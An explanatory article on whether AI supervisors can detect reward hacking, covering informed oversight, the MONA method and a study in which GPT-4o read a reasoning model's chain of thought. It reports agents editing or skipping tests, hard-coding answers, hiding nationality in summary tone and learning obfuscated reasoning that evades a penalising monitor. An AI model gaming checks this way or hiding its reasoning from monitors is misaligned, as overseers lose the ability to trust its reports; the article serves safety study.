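# Can a more capable AI supervisor detect when another AI is optimising a flawed reward?

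## Reward hacking and the idea of an AI supervisor

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in how its designers measure success, without doing what they wanted. It arises mostly in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a system attempts a task many times, receives a number (the reward) for each attempt, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Researchers have documented it in game-playing programs, in simulated robots and, in many cases since late 2024, in language models that write software and do office work. One proposed remedy is a second AI system that watches the first, works out what it is pursuing and raises an alarm. Here, the agent is the system that does the task. A supervisor is any AI system that judges the agent's conduct, whether stronger or weaker than the agent, and a monitor is a supervisor that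 automatically scores or flags the agent's records.

### How a proxy reward fails

Designers can seldom measure what they want directly, so they train on a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for the intended goal. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the examples of user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation and passing unit tests as a proxy for working code. A unit test runs code on a known input and compares the result with the right answer.

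Suppose a function that returns the number of days in a month wrongly gives 28 for every February, so it fails a test that expects 29 for February 2024. A coding agent receives a reward of 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise. It can add the leap-year rule, which fixes the bug. It can add a line that returns 29 only for February 2024, which leaves 2028 wrong. Or it can change 29 to 28 in the test file, which leaves the bug in place. All three changes earn a reward of 1. Now suppose the bug is hard to fix, and that out of 100 early attempts, five fix it correctly, ten edit the test and the rest fail. Training makes the actions in the 15 rewarded attempts more likely, and two thirds of those attempts edited the test.

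*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of reward hacking, both of which appear here. Special-casing February 2024 is reward gaming, because it exploits a gap in what the tests cover, and more tests would help. Editing the test file is reward tampering, because it interferes with the process that computes the reward, and better tests don't prevent it if the agent can rewrite them too.

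Real coding agents have exploited flawed rewards. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built programming tasks that made it easy to hard-code answers or edit test files, and observed explicit reward hacking by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes an agent that wrote a new file into a project's test directory while acknowledging in its reasoning an instruction to leave the tests alone.

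More training can make reward hacking worse, even when the proxy reward was sensible to begin with. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) calls the difference between the intended reward and the proxy reward for a given output the proxy gap. Early in training the gap matters little, because work that scores well is mostly good work. Strong optimisation then pushes the system towards unusual outputs that the designers hardly considered when they built the proxy, and superficial marks of quality can decide how these outputs score. This is a case of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the example of a cleaning robot whose success, under ordinary conditions, correlates with how much bleach it uses. If the robot is rewarded for using bleach, it may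 pour the bleach down the drain.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents of different sizes on nine proxy rewards in four simulated environments. In one, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway. The intended goal was short journeys, and the proxy was high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, but larger ones learned to stop their cars on the slip road, which kept the motorway traffic fast and left the waiting cars stuck. For five of the nine proxies, the intended reward fell as the networks grew. For four of those five, the fall was abrupt, and the trend among smaller networks gave little warning of it. In most of the cases they checked, the proxy and the intended reward still correlated positively, so a good correlation is weak protection against reward hacking.

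The trend is less clear for language models. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) compared four pairs of openly available models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, and found that the training raised the rate of specification gaming by 32% to 170%. But Rogero surveyed several benchmarks and found mixed results on whether more capable models cheat more often, and some recent models do much better on particular tests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its production safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time on difficult or impossible tasks, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI cautions in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a lack of observed failures in these tests does not establish reliability in other settings.

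In *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design*, Beren (2026) doubts that anyone could ever finish repairing rewards as their flaws come to light, because almost no non-trivial reward is perfectly specified. Even "win this game of Go" depends on a computer that keeps the score, which an agent could in principle hack.

### Three proposals, 2016 to 2022

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests making the reward function an agent. A reward function is usually static, so it cannot respond when an agent searches for its weaknesses. A reward agent could explore the environment and look for situations that the first system rates highly but a human would rate low. Amodei and colleagues add that the reward agent must be "more powerful (in a somewhat subtle sense)" than the agent it checks, but they do not explain the sense. They also mention systems with several parts that are trained on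 different objectives and check one another. These suggestions take up one paragraph in a list of preliminary ideas, and the paper reports no experiments testing them.

The same paper raised the problem of scalable oversight, which at that time was mainly about how long supervision takes. A designer might want the robot to satisfy a user who spends hours inspecting the office, but nobody can spend hours on every training example, so training relies on signals that are quick to check, such as visible dirt. The focus has since shifted from time towards ability, and the term now covers methods for supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check alone. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes a 2022 definition by Bowman and colleagues, in which the difficulty is supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills the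 task requires.

Leike and colleagues offered such a method in 2018 under the name of recursive reward modelling. A reward model is a network that learns from human feedback to predict how a person would rate an outcome, and its predictions then serve as the reward. The procedure runs in steps:

1. A person gives feedback on a task simple enough to judge unaided. The feedback trains a reward model, and the reward model trains a first agent.
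2. That agent helps the person to judge a harder task, for example by summarising data, solving sub-problems or interpreting the internals of the next agent. The assisted feedback trains the second agent.
3. The second agent helps with judging the third, and so on.

Leike and colleagues gave the example of an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take far too long, so helper agents summarise the plot, check the grammar and track character development, and a person uses their help to judge the novel. The scheme relies on the assumption that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues compared this to problems in computer science where finding a solution may take exponential time but checking one is quick. They left open whether small errors by an early helper grow into large errors further up the chain.

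Pan and colleagues tested how well detectors could classify an agent as acceptable or problematic. Each detector was given a trusted policy, meaning an agent that humans had verified as acceptable though not the best. It compared the actions the two agents chose in the same situations and treated a large difference as a sign of trouble. A detector can be graded by how often it gives a randomly chosen problematic agent a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen acceptable one; guessing would score 50%. Across five versions of the task, the detectors scored between 45% and 89%, and each scored below 60% on at least one version. On the motorway task described above, two of the three scored 53% and 55%. The samples were small, with 10 to 23 agents per version.

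The trusted policy in these tests was a small or medium-sized network, because the smaller networks did not cheat. This is nearly the reverse of the 2016 condition. Using such a policy as a reference is also difficult because behaviour unlike anything in it may be a loophole or an excellent solution. Leike and colleagues had already raised this difficulty with AlphaGo's move 37, a move in a game of Go that no human would have recommended and that changed the course of the game.

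By 2026, AI was commonly used to supervise other AI, at least in simple forms. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, notes that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, including in safety evaluations, and that the people in charge may struggle to verify this oversight. More elaborate schemes are less established. *Comprehension Audits* finds no documented case of a leading laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) says it is too early to rank recursive reward modelling against alternatives for deployed agents.

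### Three claims in one proposal

The proposal bundles together three claims, and evidence for one of them can leave the others untouched.

One assumption behind an AI supervisor is that it can infer what another agent is optimising. Leike and colleagues described the reward an agent *seems* to pursue as the one an ideal observer would infer from its behaviour. But behaviour often fits more than one goal. An agent that adds a leap-year rule may be trying to write correct code or to pass tests, and a supervisor can tell which from its behaviour only when the two goals conflict. In practice, many monitors look for forbidden acts instead, which is easier. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts manipulating the tests as reward hacking even when the agent's final answer is correct. A monitor can be excellent at detecting such edits without revealing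 anything about the agent's aims.

The second claim is that greater ability makes a supervisor better at detecting reward hacking. This is plausible, since a stronger model should follow more complicated code and notice stranger tricks. But recursive reward modelling relies on the assumption that judging is easier than doing, and if that is right, a weaker supervisor might often be enough. Greater ability also helps the agent. Beren (2025), in *Preliminary Thoughts On Reward Hacking*, expects more capable agents to become better at finding inputs that fool a learned reward. A theoretical objection is that even a supervisor smarter than the agent can be fooled if it does not know how the agent produced its work. The capability gap, meaning the difference in general ability between supervisor and agent, is what matters for this claim.

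The third claim is that several supervisors or agents can pool what they see. Leike and colleagues imagined one agent proposing how to break an evaluation into parts and another pointing out any parts it missed. Pooling helps to the extent that the members make different mistakes. Amodei and colleagues conceded that when several rewards are combined, some bad behaviour might affect all of them in a correlated way, and Wang and colleagues note that a model trained on an AI judge's feedback picks up the judge's blind spots. Agents in the group might also collude, working together towards a goal that their supervisors have not sanctioned.

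### What a supervisor can see

A transcript is the record of one agent's run. Developers may give a supervisor all or part of the transcript, or material from inside the agent's neural network.

| Evidence | In the February example | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output | The finished function | The edited test file, if the supervisor gets only the function |
| Actions | Each command and file edit, with the results | The reason for an edit |
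| Chain of thought: the text a model writes before it acts or answers | A remark that changing the expected value would be quicker | Anything the model works out without writing it down |
| Activations: the numbers inside the network as it runs | The reading of a probe, a small classifier that looks for signs of cheating | Cheating unlike the probe's training examples |
| Many transcripts together | The same odd edit in forty separate runs | Details lost in the volume |

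The most common supervisor for the first three rows is an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade or flag what it reads. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), for example, gave a judge 166 code edits, one at a time, from 42 runs that contained hacks, and asked it to decide whether each edit was meant to pass the tests by illegitimate means. A judge that sees only one edit at a time cannot connect an innocent-looking edit with a later one that exploits it. Gabor and colleagues found that their LLM judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases and that extra tests hidden from the agent added little.

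Models can openly discuss how their work will be graded in their chains of thought, which OpenAI calls "verbalized metagaming". But this reasoning is hard to interpret. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues noticed that models mentioned loopholes more often after reinforcement learning, but could not tell whether the models considered loopholes more or just wrote down more of their reasoning.

### Two kinds of error

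A monitor can miss a real case or flag an innocent one. The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of real cases that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags. Suppose a monitor reads ten runs on the February task:

| Run | What the agent did | Reward hack? | Flagged? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Added the leap-year rule | No | No |
| 2 | Changed the expected value in the test | Yes | Yes |
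| 3 | Added the rule and a new test for 2028 | No | Yes |
| 4 | Returned 29 for February 2024 only | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Read the tests, then added the rule | No | No |
| 6 | Hid the failure behind a catch-all error handler | Yes | No |
| 7 | Tried an honest repair that failed | No | No |
| 8 | Deleted the failing test | Yes | Yes |
| 9 | Reported that it could not find the bug | No | No |
| 10 | Ran out of time | No | No |

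Four runs are hacks and the monitor flags three of them, so its detection rate is 75%. The other six are innocent and it flags one, a false-positive rate of about 17%. That false positive, run 3, is a realistic mistake. *FrogNano* (2026), which lists automatic detectors for coding agents, treats overlap between an agent's changes and the graded tests only as a reason to look closer, because the overlap is usually a legitimate new test or an adaptation to changed code.

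A monitor's detection rate and false-positive rate are hard to interpret separately. A monitor that flags everything detects 100% of hacks, but its false-positive rate is also 100%. The share of alarms that point to real hacks also depends on how rare hacks are.

Both rates depend on the conditions of the test, so every case below reports three of them: how capable the supervisor was relative to the agent, what it could see, and whether developers had trained the agent against it or the agent expected a check. A supervisor that does well in one test may do worse when the agent has been trained against it or expects a check. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argue in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that penalising the misbehaviour a supervisor catches also teaches an agent which misbehaviour goes unnoticed. Such training can produce evasion, in which the agent changes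 its behaviour in ways that make the supervisor less accurate but continues to misbehave. In Pan and colleagues' 2022 benchmark, the reference policy was small or medium-sized, the detectors saw only choices of action, and no agent had trained against them. Pan and colleagues warned that a detector used in training would have to withstand an agent optimising against it.

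## Informed oversight: why a smarter supervisor can be fooled

Even a smarter supervisor can be fooled if it doesn't know how the agent produced its work. Researchers raised this objection well before anyone could test it on language models. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who wanted to train agents on the judgements of a smarter overseer, called it the informed oversight problem. The researcher Jessica Taylor, writing as jessicat, stated it formally in *Informed oversight* (2016).

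### The condition on the score

In Taylor's version, a weak agent, A, produces an output y. A strong supervisor, B, sees only this output and gives it a score B(y). Training pushes A to maximise that score, but what matters is U(y), the output's real value.

The arrangement works if B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to A. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in an online reference work, defines an agent as efficient relative to you if it never makes an error that you can systematically predict in advance. B may still make mistakes, even large ones, but A must be unable to tell beforehand which outputs B will overrate. Write E for what A expects, given everything A knows:

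E[U(y)] = E[B(y)] + E[U(y) − B(y)]

The last term is the error that A expects in B's score. If it is zero for every output A could choose, the output with the highest expected score also has the highest expected value. But if A can predict that B will overrate some output, A can gain by producing it.

### A copied picture

Christiano's example was an agent told to draw an original picture. It could cheat by copying an existing picture and changing a few details. The agent needs only one picture to copy, but a supervisor has to consider every picture that might be the source before it can rule out copying.

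B can judge well and still reward copying. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a polished picture is worth 9 if it is original and 0 if it is a copy, and B can't tell which by looking. A can also draw a clumsy original, worth 6, which B scores correctly. B knows that 30% of polished pictures are copies, so it gives each of them 0.7 × 9 = 6.3, which is right on average. A knows that its own polished picture is a copy, but it still scores higher with the copy than with the clumsy original. If B assumes instead that 40% are copies, the score for a polished picture drops to 5.4 and A scores higher with the clumsy original. But then an agent that can draw a polished original also scores higher by drawing a clumsy one.

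B's scores are accurate given what B can see, but the condition requires them to be accurate given what A knows. A ran the computation that produced y, which gives it evidence about how good y is that B may lack, even if B knows more in general. The argument that a smarter supervisor must be able to detect cheating falsely assumes that B's greater general knowledge includes everything A knows about this particular y.

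One of Taylor's examples shows how hard it can be for B to work out from an output how it was produced. It uses a one-way function, which is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. SHA-256, for instance, turns any input into a string of 256 bits. Suppose the task is to produce a string that is *not* the SHA-256 output of 111 followed by some short string x. An honest agent picks 256 bits at random. A cheating agent picks an x of, say, 128 bits, puts 111 in front and runs the function once. Both results look random. To recognise the cheat by brute force, B would have to try up to 2^128 values of x, which would take about ten trillion years at a billion billion tries a second. Greater intelligence helps only if B finds a weakness in the function itself. Otherwise B has to give both strings the same score, so training does not favour the honest one.

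Recursive reward modelling relies on work being easier to judge than to do, but in these examples bad work is easier to produce than to recognise. Taylor also described a less artificial case, in which the supervisor wants cat pictures that contain no hidden messages but cannot tell which ones do. Hiding information in innocent-looking material is called steganography, and a version of it appeared in the training experiments described below.

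### Flaws that nobody was looking for

Christiano saw some hope in the case where an agent plots against its supervisor, because a smarter supervisor that could watch the agent think would see which attack was coming and prepare for it. In an online discussion of these ideas, one participant objected that the agent may not be plotting at all. Suppose that a line of thought unrelated to the supervisor happens to lead to outputs that the supervisor overrates. Training will strengthen that line of thought. A supervisor that searches the agent's thoughts for signs of an attack will find nothing, because the optimisation that found the flaw took place in the training process.

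This is a problem for any supervisor that works by inferring an agent's aims, since the agent may have no aim that corresponds to the hack. Another participant replied that training changes a model gradually, so the supervisor could inspect a series of earlier versions, find when the flaw appeared and retrain from just before it. But this works only if the supervisor recognises the flaw in at least one version. The same participant accepted that the method fails if training can reach the exploit without passing through a version that looks unacceptable.

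### Showing the supervisor how the work was made

One remedy is to let B see A's thought processes as well as y. Taylor agreed that B could then use all the information A has, which would satisfy the condition. For example, if a drawing agent opened an image file before it started, B can look at the same file. But if the agent memorised the image during training, the source is somewhere in the network's weights and won't appear in any log of its actions. B would then have to understand something about how A works inside, and Taylor wanted a solution that assumed less. Partial access can still help, and later experiments found that monitors do better when they can read a model's written reasoning.

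A could also explain its work. A comment on Arbital's *Informed oversight*, which carries Taylor's text, points out that explanations help much more in some of the examples than in others. In one, A fills in part of a Sudoku grid, and the work is good if it fits some complete solution. B can solve the puzzle, but if its solution differs from A's, it can't tell whether A's part is good. A can show that it is by revealing the rest of the grid. B can withhold credit until A does so, and an honest agent loses nothing by this.

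In the hidden-message and cheating-string examples, a short proof can show only that work is bad. The proof that a string is a cheat is the x that produced it, and an agent that wants a high score has an incentive to hide x. The comment leaves open how a supervisor could elicit such negative arguments. Rewarding the agent for information as well as quality creates another distortion, because the agent may then choose actions that give it a lot to reveal.

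### A much stronger supervisor

Christiano also argued that a supervisor much stronger than the agent may be adequate in practice, even without a guarantee. This is plausible for some kinds of cheating. If A has seen a million pictures, a fast enough B can compare y with all of them, and doubling the collection only doubles the work. Reward hacks in software are often even easier to catch, since B can find an edited test by comparing two versions of a file. But with the one-way function, each extra bit in x doubles B's work and adds almost nothing to A's, so no realistic capability gap is large enough. The gap needed therefore depends on how quickly the work of checking grows, which a developer may not know in advance.

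Using a more capable supervisor also has practical obstacles. Training needs a great many scores, and a supervisor that costs ten times as much to run can give only a tenth as many for the same money. And no much stronger AI exists to supervise the most capable agent of the day, unless a method such as recursive reward modelling can build one from weaker systems.

A supervisor could instead refuse credit for anything it doesn't understand. Christiano objected that this would rule out a large range of things that AI could do. For example, an AI might recommend a design for a particle accelerator and defend it with physics that nobody can follow. Approving the design would be risky, but the supervisor would have to refuse it credit even if the physics were correct.

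### MONA: approval in place of results

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) partly accept that drawback. Their method, developed at Google DeepMind, leaves the supervisor unchanged and changes what the agent can learn from. It is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high total reward through an undesired strategy with at least two steps that are each necessary but not sufficient for that reward. For example, an agent might first tamper with a sensor and later earn reward from the false readings.

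Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its immediate reward and with the rewards that follow. This is how an agent learns to plan, and also how it learns set-up steps that pay off only later. MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, removes the later rewards. In their place the supervisor gives its own forecast of how useful the step will be, and the agent learns to maximise

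r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where s is the situation, a is the action, r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the supervisor's approval. The supervisor must give its approval without seeing how the action turned out.

An agent might write tests and then write code that is graded by those tests. Thorough tests might earn 0.9 and the resulting code 0.6, while trivial tests earn 0.8 and the resulting code 1.0. Ordinary training compares the totals, 1.5 and 1.8, and reinforces trivial tests. At the first step, MONA compares only 0.9 and 0.8, so it reinforces thorough tests. This works even if the supervisor doesn't notice the hack, as long as it rates the step that sets up the hack slightly lower than the honest alternative.

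Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three environments:

| Environment | Task | Hack learned by ordinary training | Behaviour learned with MONA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test-driven development | Write ten tests for a programming problem, then code that passes them | Trivial tests and code that solves only those | More varied tests and better code |
| Loan applications | Summarise an application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary alone | Nationality encoded in the tone of the summary | Decisions that don't depend on nationality |
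| Camera Dropbox | Push one block into a hole on a small grid, watched by a camera that ends the episode | Block the camera, then push in both blocks for double reward | One block in the hole |

In the first two, the agent was Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and a fixed copy of the same model scored the agent's first step, so there was almost no capability gap between them. Both kinds of training used the scorer's ratings as reward.

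On the programming task, the scorer judged whether each test was valid and correct but was not told to judge how much the tests covered. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was exploiting this heavily. When asked for a function to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, then wrote a function that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent also tried the hack during training but did not learn it. The ordinary agent reached a higher measured reward, but the MONA agent did better on high-quality tests that neither had seen.

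The loan experiment resembles Taylor's problem of hidden messages. The researchers built artificial data in which the "correct" decision always matched nationality (accept if Welsh, reject if English) and matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time. With +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The monitor read the agent's entire summary and penalised even indirect references to nationality. The penalties for both the MONA agent and the ordinary agent soon fell close to zero. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, but the ordinary agent scored more, which should have been impossible without information about nationality.

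Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on each application. The ordinary agent's performance fell sharply and the MONA agent's didn't. The ordinary agent had learned to describe the same facts more harshly for English applicants. A teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 had a "very low debt-to-income ratio" if Welsh and "very little disposable income" if English. Each summary looks unremarkable alone, so the monitor could read every word and still miss the signal. The researchers found it by rerunning the agent on altered applications, which a monitor with a single transcript can't do.

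A mistake in one of these runs bears on whether such hacks need intent. The researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so the agent earned *more* for mentioning nationality. It still left nationality out and encoded it in the tone, so a penalty can't have driven the agent to hide it in that run. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality and that this habit shaped what it learned in training.

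In Camera Dropbox, the researchers varied how many steps ahead the training optimised. The agent didn't learn to block the camera at one step, which is MONA, but increasingly did at longer horizons. The researchers also started with an agent that always cheated, and training it with MONA stopped the cheating.

### What MONA costs and what it leaves open

MONA almost always gets less measured reward than ordinary training because it doesn't optimise the total. Nothing of value was lost in the programming task, where the measured reward was flawed, but when the reward is sound, a lower reward means worse performance. Farquhar and colleagues think AlphaGo's move 37 would have been difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because human experts could not foresee its value. They advise against using MONA on current systems and recommend better monitoring first.

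How much performance MONA gives up depends on the supervisor's foresight. Farquhar and colleagues prove that there is no loss with perfect foresight. If approval reflects how well an expert would do from that point on, the agent does at least as well as the expert. David Lindner, one of the MONA researchers, is optimistic about going well beyond that in his interview with Filan (2025), *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*. He finds research proposals much easier to evaluate than to invent, so he expects that feedback from good researchers could train an agent that does better research than they do. This again assumes that judging is easier than doing. In MONA, that assumption mainly supports the hope for good performance, and the protection against multi-step hacks requires less from the supervisor.

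MONA's success on this task may come partly from the scorer's preference for thorough tests. Filan pointed out that trivial tests are still correct, so a scorer that judged only correctness would rate them as highly as thorough ones, and MONA would not discourage the trivial ones. Lindner replied that the scorer probably had some preference for thorough tests despite its instructions, as a human would, but acknowledged that the team had not run the experiment with correctness alone. He also said that the team had not achieved the realistic demonstrations it had hoped for.

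MONA doesn't solve the informed oversight problem within a single step. An agent that copies a picture produces one output and receives one score, and it still knows more than its supervisor. The programming task had the same problem, because an agent could write code that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are usually easier to detect than multi-step ones, and advise designers to make each step no larger than a supervisor can evaluate accurately. Lindner suggested judging an agent's approach after an hour if the agent would otherwise work for a day.

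The protection also weakens if the approval depends on outcomes. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers had a frozen model make the decision from each summary and used the outcome as the approval. The agent soon learned to sway the frozen model through the tone of the summary, and the hack returned. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a later reproduction, treats the choice of approval as an open problem, because approval that depends entirely on outcomes turns MONA back into ordinary reinforcement learning.

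A better forecaster can cause the same problem. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a supervisor that consults a prediction market, in which traders bet on how much reward each loan summary will lead to. Some traders might notice the coded nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The supervisor would then approve the summary without learning why the reward would be high. Filan concluded that MONA is safe if the supervisor either doesn't foresee that a hack will lead to a high reward, or foresees it and also sees what is wrong with the hack. The danger is a supervisor that can predict that a plan will score well but can't see that it does so by cheating. Lindner agreed, but expected that combination to be rare.

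## A weaker model reads a stronger model's reasoning

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought in ordinary language, which gives a supervisor an easy but partial way to see how an agent produced its work. In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI published *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, in which an older and weaker model supervised the most capable model the company then had. The weaker model detected 95% of instances of two common reward hacks when it could read the agent's reasoning and 60% when it could not. In a second experiment, the researchers penalised an agent whenever its reasoning set off the monitor, and the agent kept cheating but the monitor no longer detected it.

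### Monitoring a real training run

The agent belonged to the same family as OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3-mini. In each training task, it had to add functionality to a code repository so that all the unit tests passed. It alternated between writing out its reasoning, viewing files and editing them.

The monitor was GPT-4o, a general-purpose chat model that was a much weaker programmer than the agent and had no training for monitoring. In the prompt, the researchers presented the agent's record as a student's work and asked whether the student had edited the tests, skipped them, made them pass without the required functionality, or hard-coded an answer. GPT-4o wrote a short report and then gave a verdict of hack or no hack. The prompt was the first one the researchers tried, and they ran the monitor while the agent was still training.

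Two hacks spread to nearly every task. In `exit(0)`, the agent used a bug to leave the environment before all the tests had run. In `raise SkipTest`, its code raised an exception that made the testing framework skip the tests. Both earned reward, so training quickly reinforced them. The rate of each hack dropped sharply after the researchers patched the bugs behind it.

A detection rate requires knowing which runs really contain a hack, and hacks are hard to label. These two were easy to find in hindsight because they leave recognisable strings in the code, so a simple text search could supply the labels. Baker and colleagues then compared three monitors on the same training run:

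| Monitor | What it read | Detection rate, exit(0) | Detection rate, raise SkipTest | Detection rate, both | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | Actions, outputs and chain of thought | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Actions, outputs and chain of thought | 17% | 6% | 12% | 83% |

Precision here is the share of flagged runs in which the text search also found one of the two hacks. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 of 1,000 runs contain one. The second monitor catches 190 of them and raises about 247 alarms in total. The other 57 may be mistakes or correct detections of hacks that the text search doesn't cover. Because the figures don't distinguish between these, they don't give a false-positive rate, and the 95% is hard to compare with results from monitors set to a fixed false-positive rate.

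The monitor also flagged hacks that worked on only one or a few problems. The agent wrote empty stand-ins for functions that the tests barely covered, altered software libraries that the tests relied on, recovered a reference solution from leftover compiled files and read expected values from the test files. In one run, the agent noted that the tests checked only a certain function and that a genuine solution would be hard, then made the function always return "true".

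Nobody has a full list of these rarer hacks, so the monitor's detection rate on them is unknown. Baker and colleagues found few that it had missed, but they describe this as anecdotal, and people who find hacks mainly by reading a monitor's alarms will rarely see the ones it misses. The monitor saved little time on the two common hacks. The researchers noticed `exit(0)` at the same time as the monitor, and although the monitor caught `raise SkipTest` first, they think they would soon have found it themselves.

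### Why a weaker monitor was enough

The agent wrote down what it was going to do. OpenAI's summary of the study, *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), quotes it writing "Let's hack". A monitor that can also read the agent's reasoning only has to understand a sentence like "let me try to skip some of the unit tests". If it sees only the code, it has to work out whether an early exit is a bug, a reasonable choice or a way round the tests, which takes programming skill, and the agent was a better programmer than the monitor.

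Baker and colleagues explain why such sentences appear. Language models first learn from human writing which continuations are likely after a given piece of text. After a remark that the task is hard and that skipping tests might work, code that skips the tests is more likely than a careful solution. The written plan therefore helps the agent carry out the hack. Training that rewards only the final result reinforces the plan along with the hack and does not discourage the agent from writing the plan down.

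This fits the informed oversight argument well. The chain of thought gave the supervisor some of what the agent knew about that piece of work, and GPT-4o's detection rate on exit(0) rose from 40% to 93% although its ability had not changed. But ability still mattered, since GPT-4o-mini read the same records and detected 12% of the hacks. It is unclear why GPT-4o-mini did worse, because it often gave no verdict, which suggests that it struggled with long inputs and instructions more than with recognising cheating.

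The experiment had no monitor as capable as the agent, so it can't show whether a stronger one would have caught the remaining 5%. Baker and colleagues reproduce two of GPT-4o's misses. In both, GPT-4o identified what the agent had done but classed it as acceptable. In one case the agent had also written some correct code. In the other, GPT-4o judged that the agent had skipped tests only for optional features. Baker and colleagues thought a stricter prompt or a majority vote over several verdicts would probably help.

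To see whether the agent expected a check, the researchers ran another monitor that looked for signs that the agent knew it was in training. This monitor flagged only a few hundred samples over the whole run, most of them wrongly.

A monitor of this kind depends on the agent continuing to write its plans down. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, gives two reasons why it might. The first is necessity, which comes from how most language models are built. They are transformers, which pass information through a fixed stack of layers for each word or part of a word. Information moves up the stack, so a result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes it down and reads it again. A long enough series of dependent steps must therefore pass through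 the chain of thought, which serves as working memory. The second reason is propensity, meaning that models may think out loud from habit on easier tasks that they could manage without doing so.

Monitoring is more robust when an agent has to write out its reasoning to do the task, because an agent that stops writing can no longer do it. Even then, the agent may not have to write down the incriminating part. Korbak and colleagues could not tell how much of the success of monitoring so far came from this necessity and how much from habit. Deleting a test takes little thought, so habit probably explains much of what an agent writes about it.

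### Penalising the stated intention

If a monitor can recognise hacks, a developer might use its verdicts to train an agent not to hack. Baker and colleagues tried this with a less capable agent on similar coding tasks. To make cheating possible, they let the agent edit the tests and the testing framework, but told it not to. They counted a run as cheating if the code passed every test as submitted but failed at least one after they undid the agent's changes to the tests. This measure misses other hacks, such as hard-coded answers, so the true rate may have been higher. The monitor was again GPT-4o, but this time it read only the agent's chain of thought, not its actions.

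One agent was rewarded only for passing the tests. It cheated more and more as training went on, and about halfway through, the monitor was detecting almost all of the cheating. This was because the agent had become more open about its plans, not because the monitor had improved.

A second agent received the reward only if it passed the tests and the monitor raised no alarm. Early in training, it produced more genuine solutions than the first agent and cheated no more often. Later its cheating increased too, though it stayed below the first agent's rate, and the monitor's detection rate fell to nearly zero. The agent's reasoning now read like ordinary debugging. It considered which functions might be at fault and what the test expected, then changed the test to make it pass. Baker and colleagues call this obfuscated reward hacking.

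Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first agent cheats in 60 of 100 runs and the monitor catches 57, leaving three undetected. The second agent cheats in 40 of 100 runs and the monitor catches one, leaving 39 undetected. The second agent cheats a third less often, but 13 times as many of its cheating runs go undetected. A developer who saw only the alarms would see them drop from 57 to one and conclude that cheating had almost stopped.

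An agent can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by not writing about it, and training reinforces whatever earns the reward. The agent can therefore learn to leave its cheating out of its reasoning without planning to deceive the monitor, a point that also arises in the debate on informed oversight.

Baker and colleagues also used the monitor to filter finished work. An agent attempted a task up to 32 times, and the filter accepted the first attempt that the monitor did not flag. Midway through training, the agent trained without the penalty cheated so much and so openly that the filter often rejected all 32 attempts. This wasted many attempts, but few hacks got through. The agent trained with the penalty could always produce an attempt that the filter accepted, but from about a quarter of the way through training, a quickly growing share of those accepted attempts were hacks.

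The design made evasion easy because the monitor didn't see the edited test, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that hacks this simple couldn't have succeeded otherwise. They expect complicated hacks to be harder to hide, since the agent may have to reason about them in writing. But they see no reason for this to remain true, because more capable models can do more without written reasoning. The section on training an agent against its monitor covers later experiments with other kinds of penalty.

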